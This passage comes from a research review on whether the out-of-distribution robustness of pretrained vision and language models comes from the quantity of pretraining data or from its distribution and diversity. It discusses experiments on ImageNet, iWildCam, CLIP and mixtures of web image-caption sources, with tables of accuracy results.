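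These copies could also be used to compare the effective robustness that the four kinds of pretraining data produce, by fine-tuning each copy and plotting its OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. Each fine-tuning run would need several repeats with different random starting points, because many of the differences in the 2020 results are only a point or two.

Using news as the single source would also favour A and C on ReCoRD and on headlines. A second set of runs with the recommended web pages as the single source would show whether the result depends on that choice. The cost of training was an obstacle in 2019, when Liu and colleagues needed 1,024 graphics processors for about a day to train one large model for 100,000 steps.

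These models would not provide any evidence about GloVe. Getting that evidence would require swapping the corpora, by fitting GloVe vectors to BERT's books and Wikipedia and training a BERT on a sample of the web crawl. If BERT stayed more robust with either corpus, the method would be the more important factor. Another test, which needs less compute, is to extract the table in BERT's bottom layer, which has one vector for each token, and give those vectors to an LSTM in place of the GloVe vectors. The pretraining text would then be the same as BERT's. If the LSTM still lost ten points between IMDb and SST-2, BERT's robustness would have to come from the pretrained layers above the table.

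## The case for the quantity of pretraining data

Controlled tests take much less compute with image classifiers than with language models. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) changed one property of an image pretraining set at a time and measured how robust the networks were after fine-tuning. They concluded that the number of images is the main influence on robustness and that several kinds of diversity make no noticeable difference. This is the best evidence for data quantity, although some of their results limit the claim.

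### How the experiments worked

Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained each network to classify images, making 90 passes through the pretraining set. They then trained it for up to 12 passes on iWildCam's roughly 130,000 camera-trap photographs and measured its macro F1. They chose iWildCam because Miller and colleagues had found that ImageNet pretraining improved robustness more there than on the other shifts tested in that study. The larger effect makes differences easier to see, but it also means most of the results come from a shift on which pretraining was already known to help.

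For every pretraining set, they trained several kinds of network, from the old AlexNet to ResNets and DenseNets, and fine-tuned them for different lengths of time, which gave them enough points to fit a linear trend. They compared each trend with two reference lines, one for networks trained on iWildCam alone and a higher one for networks pretrained on all of ImageNet.

Including networks from the middle of fine-tuning could have distorted the trends. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that the effective robustness of pretrained models rises during fine-tuning on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, peaks, and then mostly or entirely disappears. Ramanujan and colleagues checked for this pattern on iWildCam and found that their ImageNet-pretrained networks instead stayed close to one line throughout fine-tuning.

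### Fewer images lower the trend

The experiments varied quantity by using random subsets of ImageNet with between 5,000 and 150,000 images, keeping all 1,000 classes and equal numbers in each. Networks pretrained on smaller subsets were less robust. With 25,000 images, or 25 per class, pretraining still produced much more robust networks than training on iWildCam alone, even though the pretraining set was a fifth the size of the fine-tuning set. With 5,000 images, pretraining no longer improved robustness. The results were similar with iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi, after its classes were made equal in size.

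This experiment does not separate the number of unique images from the total amount of training. Over 90 passes, a network trained on 25,000 images processes 2.25 million images, repeats included, while a network trained on all of ImageNet processes about 115 million. The small subsets might have done worse partly because the networks trained so briefly.

An earlier paper, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020), separated the effect of dataset size from that of training length. The researchers pretrained a network for every combination of the two, using 1 million to 13 million images from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection to which ImageNet belongs. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video frames. For a fixed number of training steps, more images always helped. More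 steps helped only up to a point. With fewer than the full 13 million images, accuracy was lower after 1.12 million steps than after 457,000, so repeating the same images could not replace adding new ones. Going from the smallest dataset and shortest training to the largest and longest removed 20 to 30% of the errors on most of these tests. However, this is the reduction in out-of-distribution error, with no correction for gains in accuracy in-distribution.

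Andreassen and colleagues measured the effective robustness of networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled images, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. On the new CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues built, effective robustness reached a higher peak during fine-tuning in networks with more pretraining data, but the peak levelled off for the largest fractions. They suspect it levelled off because every network trained for the same number of steps, which was too few to make full use of the largest sets. Random fractions of one collection have the same mix of sources and styles, so this is perhaps the cleanest evidence that quantity by itself raises effective robustness. However, the advantage faded by the end of fine-tuning.

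The extra data seem to need to come from outside the task's own dataset, since more images from the same source only move a model along the usual line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift.

### Variety with the number of images fixed

If quantity is what matters, changing the variety of a pretraining set while keeping its size fixed should not change the robustness trend. Ramanujan and colleagues tested this in several ways.

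They first varied the number of classes and the number of images per class while keeping the total number of images fixed. A total of 60,000 images, for example, could be 600 images of each of 100 classes, or fewer images of each of more classes. Having four times as many classes gave the same trend as having four times as many images per class, and the result was the same with 300,000 images.

Next they tested the effect of variety within classes. They grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, each with 12 subclasses. The broad class "bird", for example, includes king penguins, quails and spoonbills. Some networks trained on all 12 subclasses and others on 8 or 4, with more images per subclass to keep the total constant. The trends were nearly identical. The same test on seven broad groups from iNaturalist, such as insects and fungi, gave the same result. They acknowledge that this cannot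 hold in the extreme, because a dataset that repeats a single image would be useless.

The subject of the pretraining images had little effect on robustness, even though the task was to recognize wildlife. ImageNet has about 600 classes of objects and 400 of animals, with around 600,000 images in each group. Pretraining on the animals gave slightly higher F1 scores than pretraining on the objects, but about the same effective robustness. Animals in the object photographs cannot explain much of this similarity, since only about 1.1% of a sample of ImageNet images had labels of both kinds. iNaturalist, which is even closer to the task, also did no better than an equal number of ImageNet images.

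The detail of the labels had some effect even when the images stayed the same. Ramanujan and colleagues merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into broader categories. Using 232 categories lowered the trend slightly, using 85 or 37 lowered it no further, and using 17 lowered it again. Even with only 5 categories, pretraining was clearly better than no pretraining. On iNaturalist, merging 5,089 classes into 13 also lowered the trend.

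These null results are good evidence against the idea that any increase in variety makes a model more robust. But the number of images varied by a factor of 256, from 5,000 to 1.28 million, while the number of classes varied by only a factor of 4 and the number of subclasses by a factor of 3. A much larger change in variety might have changed the trend too.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned networks on infographics and tested them on sketches, using images from DomainNet, a benchmark that has the same kinds of object in several styles. Pretraining on 25,000 images gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on 150,000. All of ImageNet gave much more, and 5,000 images again gave none. The sixfold change in quantity made no visible difference on this shift, just as a fourfold change in the number of classes had made none on iWildCam. Merging the labels into 232 categories,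 however, removed nearly all the benefit of pretraining.

Ramanujan and colleagues' explanation of the animal and object result also relies on diversity. They suggest that any sufficiently diverse set of classes teaches a network to ignore irrelevant changes in an image, and that beyond some level more diversity adds very little. On this view, all their ImageNet and iNaturalist subsets were already diverse enough, so only quantity seemed to matter.

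### Fractals and generated photographs

Pretraining on a million images of the wrong kind improves robustness less than pretraining on far fewer photographs. FractalDB-1k is a collection of computer-generated fractals in 1,000 classes, which look very unlike wildlife. Pretraining on it gave more robust networks than no pretraining, but much less robust ones than pretraining on the same number of photographs. Natural-looking images still gave much more robust networks when there were ten times as many fractals.

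The team also used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, to make an imitation of ImageNet from 80 different prompts per class. The imitation worked as well as real photographs at 150,000 images and slightly worse at 1.2 million, though still far better than fractals. Ramanujan and colleagues suspect that the generated images too often show an object in the centre of an uncluttered scene, so that after a while more images add little new information. If they are right, the generated set lacked variety, and adding more images could not make up for that.

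They still recommend finding a few sources that work well and collecting as many images as possible from them, because looking for new sources often takes more time. This is sensible advice for iWildCam, as long as those sources keep producing varied images.

Recent work on models that learn from unlabelled images also suggests that more images are not always better. In *DINOv3* (2025), networks trained for 200,000 steps on raw web images scored 70.3% on ObjectNet, while networks trained equally long on a better-balanced set of images, selected by clustering, scored 72.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by only 0.6 points, from 84.8% to 85.4%. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) studies pretraining in which a network learns to match the output of another version of itself. It reports that, for a fixed amount of training, a smaller random subset can do better than the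 complete dataset. The outcome depended on the dataset, the amount of training and the method of evaluation, so the rule that more images always help for a fixed number of steps does not hold for every kind of pretraining.

### Signs of saturation

On iWildCam, the trend did not noticeably rise when the pretraining data grew nearly 700-fold, from 579,000 to 400 million images. Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million pairs from YFCC, 15 million pairs from LAION and OpenAI's 400 million pairs. All of them fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Networks pretrained on all 579,000 images in iNaturalist fell on much the same line.

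The simplest reading is that the benefit of more pretraining data levels off at or below the size of iNaturalist. An earlier version of the study also suggested this. *On the Connection Between Pre-Training Data Diversity and Robustness* (Ramanujan et al., 2022) reported that most of its changes to the pretraining data had minimal impact on the ImageNet line. The 2023 paper's emphasis on quantity comes from experiments with far fewer images than ImageNet has.

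A gain from quantity could also be cancelling out a loss from something else, since CLIP learns from noisy captions instead of clean labels. To hold the method fixed, Ramanujan and colleagues trained CLIP models on 10 million, 50 million and 100 million pairs from LAION, all for the same number of steps, and tested them zero-shot. On ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, the models followed about the same trend at all three sizes, well above models trained on ImageNet alone. This result fits the saturation explanation and agrees with Nguyen and colleagues, who also attributed little of CLIP's robustness to the size of its training set. Ramanujan and colleagues think a tenfold range may be too narrow to show an effect.

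It is also hard to tell a true plateau from ordinary diminishing returns. Researchers often describe the error of a model trained on n examples by a power law,

error(n) = αn^(−c) + ε,

where ε is the error that no amount of data removes and c sets how fast the rest shrinks. Suppose that the distance between a trend line and its highest possible position shrinks in the same way. With c = 0.3, going from 25,000 images to 1.28 million would close 69% of the distance, and going on to 400 million would close another 25%, which ought to be visible on a graph. With c = 0.6, the two steps would close 91% and 9%, and the second could easily get lost in the scatter of the points. Nobody has measured c for effective robustness on iWildCam, so the CLIP result is compatible with a small remaining benefit.

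The type of distribution shift, rather than the data, may also limit how much pretraining helps. On ImageNetV2, pretraining barely helps however much data is used. The best pretrained model in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) had only 1.80 points of effective robustness on it, even though one of the models was trained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

### From 1 billion to 100 billion images

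In the largest experiment on quantity so far, performance saturated on some tests but not on others. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion captioned images from the web with almost no filtering, then drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained CLIP-like models on each set until every model had processed 100 billion image-caption pairs, which meant 100 passes through the smallest set and one through the largest. The table gives the error rates of the largest model, in percent.

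| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Household objects from around the world (Dollar Street), zero-shot | 50.0 | 48.6 | 47.4 |
| Landmarks, zero-shot | 48.1 | 40.1 | 38.8 |
| Guessing where a Dollar Street photograph was taken, from 10 examples per place | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Increasing the pretraining data from 10 billion to 100 billion images did not significantly change performance on ImageNet and similar benchmarks taken together (p = 0.9). It did significantly improve performance on tests with geographically diverse images (p = 0.002), most of all in guessing locations.

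Wang and colleagues did not calculate effective robustness, and guessing locations is a different task from naming objects. Their Dollar Street object test is closer to a natural shift, since they matched its categories to ImageNet classes. From 1 billion to 10 billion images, accuracy rose by 4.0 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on Dollar Street. From 10 billion to 100 billion, it rose by 0.7 on ImageNet and 1.2 on Dollar Street. The larger gain on the unfamiliar images in the second step is what we would expect if effective robustness were rising, but these are differences of about a point between single models, so the evidence is weak.

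Most other recent studies change several things at once. For example, *nnFoundation* (2026) found that pretraining on a large, varied collection of 3D medical scans improved results on scans from other hospitals and machines. The gain could come from the collection's size or its variety.

### Why more data of one kind might help

More pretraining data may improve robustness because it contains more examples of rare features. A visual feature that occurs in one of every 10,000 images would appear two or three times in a set of 25,000, but about 128 times in a set of 1.28 million. A network can learn little that generalizes from two or three examples. Rare features may add little to ID accuracy, where common cues are enough, but they could matter when those cues fail.

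Wang and colleagues similarly attribute their gains on geographically diverse images partly to rare cultural concepts, which a model needs a great deal of data to learn. Every model in their study processes 100 billion pairs, so a concept that appears once in 10 million pairs comes up about 10,000 times during training, whichever of the three datasets is used. A model trained on the smallest set sees 100 different pictures of the concept 100 times each, while one trained on the largest sees 10,000 different pictures once each. The extra data therefore add variety among the examples of each rare concept. Many people would call this diversity, so the quantity and diversity explanations differ little here.

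There is also some indirect evidence from ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues looked at the 4.8% of test images that every standard model in their collection got wrong. A JFT-pretrained network, at the peak of its effective robustness, got 10% of these right (237 images from 198 classes). This fits the idea that the network had learned something the standard models had not, but the researchers found no pattern when they looked through the images, so it isn't clear what it had learned.

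A second possible reason is that more pretraining makes a model less likely to rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that works on the training data but not in general, such as the bush behind an animal in a photo. Often both the shortcut and the real rule fit the fine-tuning data, so the model could learn either. If pretraining has already made the animal's shape easy to recognize, the model may learn to use the shape during fine-tuning.

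In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this idea directly, though on text. They pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books, in about the same proportions each time. They then fine-tuned each model to sort artificial sentences into two groups, using examples that fit two different rules. In one task, every sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second group had neither. To find out which rule each model had learned, they tested it on sentences with only one of the two cues.

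When the data fitted only one rule, nearly all the models could learn it, even if it was grammatical. The exceptions were models pretrained on less than 100 million words, which did poorly on two grammatical rules. When both rules fitted, models at all four sizes of pretraining data mostly chose the superficial one. Only the published RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, chose the grammatical rule with any regularity, and even it often chose the superficial one. So the models needed far more text to prefer the grammatical features than to recognize them.

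Warstadt and colleagues also mixed in a few sentences that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to that rule when such sentences made up somewhere between 0.1% and 0.3% of the fine-tuning data. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely. This comparison is more informative than the one with the published RoBERTa, which had also trained on news and other web text. It is still imperfect because the researchers chose the model size and training settings separately for each amount of text.

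There is less evidence from images. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) tested models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and measured accuracy on the group of faces where each model did worst. This accuracy is low when a model relies on a shortcut that does not fit that group. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet raised it by 6% for a vision transformer but by only 1.5% for a convolutional network. ImageNet-21k has many more classes as well as more images, so this comparison does not test quantity alone. For iWildCam, it is still a guess that networks with more pretraining data pay less attention to the background, because Ramanujan and colleagues did not measure this.

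## The case for the training distribution and its diversity

The opposing view is that a model's robustness depends on what its training data contain, not on how much there is. The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, which OpenAI trained differently from ordinary ImageNet models in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues tried to rule out five possible causes of its robustness one by one: the size of the training set, the distribution of the images, the use of language in training, the use of language prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to give matching images and texts similar vectors and mismatched ones dissimilar vectors. They concluded that the image distribution accounts for almost all of the robustness.

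### Captions and labels on the same photographs

CLIP learns from captions and an ImageNet classifier learns from class labels, but the two usually also learn from different images. To separate the effects of these two differences, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and labels. An old release of ImageNet lists the web addresses of its photographs, so the researchers could look up the title, description and tags of those that came from Flickr. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 ImageNet training images with their original text. The text is often indirect. For example, a picture of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night", and one of a rocking chair is titled "Silent Rocker". Still, the class name appears somewhere in the text for 94% of the images.

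They trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same kind of image network on the images and labels. They also trained classifiers on random subsets of the data, which allows comparisons between models with similar ImageNet accuracy. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
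| CLIP, original captions | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Classifier, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| CLIP, class names as captions | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Classifier, all the images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The caption model's ImageNet accuracy is almost exactly halfway between those of the two smaller classifiers. If captions made models more robust, the caption model should score above the halfway point between the same two classifiers on the other test sets. It scores 1 to 1.5 points below that point on three of them and about 2 points above it on ObjectNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model follow roughly the same trend, and that neither is nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

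Half a million captions may be too few to learn much from. To test this, researchers trained a new image network to match the frozen text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

All these caption models are weak classifiers, and a gain in robustness is hard to see when a model gets fewer than 3% of sketches right. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, avoided this problem with an easier task. Their dataset, JANuS, has captions and labels for images of only 100 ImageNet classes, so models trained from scratch can reach about 90% accuracy. Captions gave no robustness advantage at any dataset size, and on larger datasets the models trained on labels were more robust than those trained on captions. The paper measured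 average accuracy on four shifts rather than effective robustness, but the two kinds of model had very similar accuracy on the smaller datasets.

### YFCC without the language model

CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr photographs, have effective robustness relative to ImageNet models. In their second main experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from this training to test whether the robustness would remain.

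They started with a network pretrained on the YFCC images alone with SimCLR. This method makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it, and trains the network to give both copies similar vectors. Then they searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes. If exactly one class appeared, they labeled the image with that class, so a photograph whose description mentions the ruins of a church was labeled "church". This left 1.69 million images, or 11.4% of the collection. The classes were very uneven in size, with a single image in one and 280,351 in another. They finished by training the network on these images for one pass.

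The resulting model, which had no language network, scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Since the first model was also slightly less accurate on ImageNet, its effective robustness was about the same.

The labels still came from captions, but the model learned from each caption only whether it contained a certain word. On this account, captions matter indirectly, by letting researchers train on a huge and varied set of images without paying anyone to label them.

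Prompts mattered for accuracy but not for robustness. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of class names and caption templates, some of them filled with random words. A few combinations raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses has the same effect. For example, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 63% on ImageNetV2 is on the ordinary trend. If a fifth of its answers are replaced with guesses, its scores fall to 60% and about 50%, because nearly all guesses among 1,000 classes are wrong. The trend predicts only 46% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 60% ImageNet accuracy, so the model appears to have gained 4 points of effective robustness.

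Several image-only contrastive methods, including SimCLR, gave little or no effective robustness when the pretraining images came from ImageNet. The contrastive loss could still help when the images are varied enough, since both YFCC models had contrastive training. A classifier trained from scratch on the YFCC labels could have tested this, but its ImageNet accuracy was too low for a useful comparison.

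### The argument that captions do help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, dispute the conclusion about language. They prove, for simplified data and linear models, that training on captions can give robustness that training on labels can't.

The first example has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, which we can think of as cows and some other animal. Each image has a core feature, the animal's appearance, which varies around y with standard deviation σ, and a background feature that barely varies. In training, the background matches the class in a share p of the images. This share is close to 100% because nearly all the cows stand on grass. At test time, the background is random. An ordinary classifier relies more on the background than on the animal's appearance because the background varies less, and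 an earlier theorem limits its test accuracy to two thirds. On images with the wrong background, it gets at most one third right.

With captions that describe everything in the image, the similarity between an image and the prompt for class y′ is approximately

(1 + σ²) · y′ · z_core + (2p − 1) · y′ · z_background,

where z_core and z_background are the values of the two features. If σ = 1, the animal's appearance has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of about 1. The model then classifies 69% of the images with the wrong background correctly and at least 81% of all images, when no model could exceed 85%. The variation among cows, which makes them hard for the classifier to learn, increases the weight on the cow here, because the model has to match each picture with its own caption and not with the caption of another cow.

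In the second mechanism, a model learns about one class from details in pictures of another. Suppose that every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, but some pictures of wolves have bare trees in the background. The label "wolf" doesn't train a classifier to recognise those trees, but a model trained on captions that mention them can learn that trees are not always green.

Both results depend on how much detail the captions contain. If the captions contain only the word "cow", the σ² term disappears, and accuracy on cows with the wrong background falls to about 50%, no better than guessing. In the tree example, captions with only the class name don't improve robustness.

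The experiments on real photographs are less convincing than the theory. Xue and colleagues mostly trained small networks on top of frozen pretrained encoders, using two captioned datasets, and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Training on captions gave more effective robustness than training on labels, and replacing the captions with labels removed some of it. But the caption-trained models had lower ID accuracy than the label-trained ones and only comparable OOD accuracy. It is also unclear how far results from small networks on frozen encoders apply to a CLIP model trained from scratch.

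The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of captions. A title like "Silent Rocker" gives almost no information about how this rocking chair differs from others. According to *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), descriptive captions are crucial to how well CLIP transfers to new tasks, and one image with a descriptive caption from the COCO dataset is worth five captioned images from YFCC. Fang and colleagues may therefore have tested captions that were unlikely to help. But OpenAI's CLIP also learned from ordinary web text, so ordinary captions are the relevant ones for explaining why that model is robust.

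Newer comparisons have not settled the dispute. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP models were consistently more robust than classifiers trained on the same mixtures of images, and suggested that richer captions might be the reason. But the classifiers also differed from CLIP in their loss and training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions.

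In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, which uses only images, on the same 10 million web images. They fitted a simple classifier to each model's features. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. They regard this as agreeing with Fang and colleagues. But the ordinary ImageNet trend predicts 52.8% and 53.5% on ImageNetV2, so neither model had any noticeable effective robustness to explain. Fitting a classifier on ImageNet removed most of the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP, and it may have done the same here. A zero-shot test would have been more informative, though DINO can't be used that way without some source of labels. Captions did help the model distinguish similar categories, raising accuracy on car models from 54.1% to 74.7%.

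For now, the evidence favours Fang and colleagues' view for ordinary web captions. The theory predicts that descriptive captions would improve robustness at a large scale, but no experiment of that size has tested this.

### How the size of the training set was ruled out

On dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on an earlier finding instead of running a new experiment. That finding was that adding images from the task's own source only moves a model along the linear trend, which doesn't show what happens when a web-sized pretraining set grows. YFCC-15M is also 32 times the size of ImageNet-Captions, so the difference in robustness between models trained on them could in principle reflect size as well as content.

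Later work at CLIP's scale supports them. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models on ImageNet-X, which marks ImageNet's test photographs for unusual features such as an odd pose or background. For each feature, they plotted accuracy on the marked images against overall accuracy. Increasing the training data from 80 million to 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs had no visible effect on this trend, but models trained on OpenAI's private dataset followed a different one. All the test images come from ImageNet, so this is a narrower test than a shift to sketches or new photographs.

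Feuer and colleagues compared models trained on roughly equal amounts of data, using 100 test classes. A ResNet-50 trained on about 1.2 million JANuS images averaged 65.5% on the four shifts, while one trained on all of ImageNet, also about 1.2 million images, averaged 50.5%. The ImageNet model was more accurate on the standard test, with 95.6% against 90.8%. Adding ImageNet-21k made its training set about ten times larger but raised its average under shift only to 53.8%. Part of the JANuS model's advantage could come from seeing more pictures of the test classes, since all the JANuS images were chosen for those classes, compared with about a tenth of ImageNet's.

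Feuer and colleagues still call more data the most reliable way to improve robustness. When they enlarged the training set from about 120,000 images to 2.4 million by adding sources, average accuracy under shift rose from 42.4% to 70.2%, although the larger sets were also more varied.

### Diversity or just a difference

Fang and colleagues changed the training distribution and robustness changed with it, which is good evidence that the distribution matters. In their abstract, they also attribute the gain to a "more diverse" distribution, a description repeated in later papers, including the one by Nguyen and colleagues. But in their experiments, Fang and colleagues did not measure the diversity of YFCC or ImageNet, or vary it while keeping everything else fixed. YFCC's 15 million assorted Flickr pictures are plausibly more varied than ImageNet, but they also differ from it in many other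 ways.

The YFCC models never trained on ImageNet's training set. OpenAI's paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* had already suggested that high effective robustness comes from minimizing the training data specific to the test distribution. On this view, an ImageNet model learns quirks of ImageNet that raise its score there and nowhere else. A model trained on other images can't learn these quirks, whether or not its training set is diverse. This explanation and the diversity explanation both predict what Fang and colleagues found.

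The second explanation fits better with the reversal that Shi and colleagues found when they replaced ImageNet with YFCC as the ID test set. Diversity alone doesn't easily explain why changing the reference would shift the advantage to the less diverse dataset. When both ID accuracies were taken into account, the average effective robustness of YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77, so most of the gain depends on using ImageNet alone as the reference.

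Tu and colleagues found that LAION models did better on unusual shapes, while models trained on OpenAI's data did better on unusual backgrounds and poses. These results are also hard to explain by overall diversity, because if one dataset were more diverse and diversity always helped, its models should have done better on all of them. Each dataset could be more varied in some respects, but then the explanation has to specify which kinds of diversity matter.

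Researchers do use the word in several senses. *Position* (2024), a paper on how 135 image and text datasets use terms such as diversity, urges their makers to measure it and not just claim it. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, tried out a number of measures and found that they often disagree. One is the Vendi score,

VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i),

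where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between all pairs of images, scaled so that they add up to 1. The score works like a count of distinct images. A set of identical pictures scores 1, and n completely dissimilar pictures score n.

A training set's diversity score depends on how one measures similarity. Sourget and colleagues compared nine training sets of handwritten digits, some with thinned, thickened or broken strokes. When they compared raw pixels, the thinned digits had the highest diversity score (38.2) and the thickened digits the lowest (13.9), but networks trained on the two sets did equally well. When they measured similarity with a pretrained image network instead, the thickened digits scored slightly higher than the thinned ones.

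On chest X-rays, most measures of image diversity correlated only weakly with the trained networks' performance. A measure of the distance between the training images and a reference set correlated more strongly. These experiments do little to refute the diversity explanation, because they were small and involved no pretraining, and the networks trained on digits were all close to perfect. But they suggest that a training set's resemblance to the expected test data can be more informative about performance than its variety.

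### Experiments that change diversity directly

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, varied the diversity within classes while keeping the number of images at about 450,000. They selected LAION images whose captions matched an ImageNet class, and loosened the matching rule to let in more varied pictures. The models trained on more varied pictures were more robust to imbalance in the training data, meaning that their accuracy depended less on how common each class was. This does not necessarily imply robustness to distribution shift, which is a different property.

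Kempf and colleagues tested the effect of diversity more directly by varying the styles in the training set. They trained some CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions and additional photographs, and others with some of these images replaced by clipart, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. They always left the test style out of the added images. The training sets were similar in size, although the one with only photographs was slightly smaller. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 15 kinds of object in the test style.

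| Test style | Mostly photographs | Photographs and the four other styles |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Clipart | 20.3 | 27.4 |
| Infographics | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| Doodles | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Paintings | 34.1 | 33.8 |

The gains on sketches and clipart were large, and effective robustness also increased. These results are the best direct evidence that stylistic diversity can improve robustness when the amount of data stays about the same. They also agree with *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), in which a CLIP model trained only on natural images had much less effective robustness on renditions and sketches than one trained on renditions.

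Ramanujan and colleagues found no benefit from more classes or subclasses on camera-trap photographs. However, they varied the range of objects and tested a shift between photographs, whereas Kempf and colleagues varied the style and tested on new styles. The two results are compatible if a training set has to vary in the same respect as the test data.

Of the added styles, clipart and paintings produced most of the improvement on sketches, while infographics and doodles added little or slightly lowered accuracy. Sketches helped most on clipart. Accuracy on sketches rose less, from 48.3% to 51.2%, when the photographs came from a web collection of 12 million images that already contained many sketches and pieces of clipart.

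## Whether mixing more sources adds robustness

Using captioned images from the web, Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of sources had lower effective robustness on each distribution shift than a model trained on only the best source in that mixture. If diversity itself made pretrained models robust, the mixtures should have produced more robust models than any of their sources alone.

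### Six sources and no overall winner

The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on six collections, one at a time.

| Collection | Origin | Image-caption pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LAION | Web pages gathered by Common Crawl | 15.5 million |
| Shutterstock | A stock-image site | 15.5 million |
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 million |
| RedCaps | 350 hand-picked Reddit forums | 11.9 million |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 million |
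| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 million |

Every model used a ResNet-50 as its image network. Varying the number of pairs and the length of training produced models of different accuracy from each collection, enough to fit a separate linear trend for each. All the tests were zero-shot, with ImageNet as the ID test set.

No collection was best on every test. Shutterstock did best on sketches and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, all six followed the same trend. Wikipedia's images, though carefully selected, did not consistently give more robustness than sources with hardly any filtering.

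### What a mixture does to the trend

The collections have different strengths, but a model trained on two of them doesn't necessarily acquire the full strengths of both. Nguyen and colleagues first mixed YFCC and LAION, taking 7.5 million pairs from each so that the mixture was as large as either collection alone. On ImageNet-R, where LAION is the better source, the mixture's trend was higher than YFCC's but lower than LAION's.

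They then dropped the limit on size and trained on all 30 million pairs, but the trend stayed almost the same. Increasing the share of YFCC moved the trend smoothly from LAION's line to YFCC's. Mixtures of YFCC and RedCaps behaved the same way. A mixture of all six collections, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on each shift than the best single collection for that shift.

The effect also appears without captions. The researchers trained ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, a similar dataset that combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet pictures. When they mixed the two datasets, using 50,000 images in total, the classifier's robustness again fell between that of classifiers trained on each source alone.

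Nguyen and colleagues also took one CLIP model trained only on YFCC and one trained only on LAION, and averaged the scores they gave each class for an image. The averaged predictions fell on the same trend as a single model trained on the half-and-half mixture. The same was true of six separately trained models and the six-way mixture. If the mixed model had learned to use what it got from LAION on paintings and what it got from YFCC on other pictures, it should have had higher effective robustness than a plain average, but it did not.

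Someone with a model trained on an existing dataset can train a second model on a new source alone and average the two to estimate where the trend for the combined data would lie.

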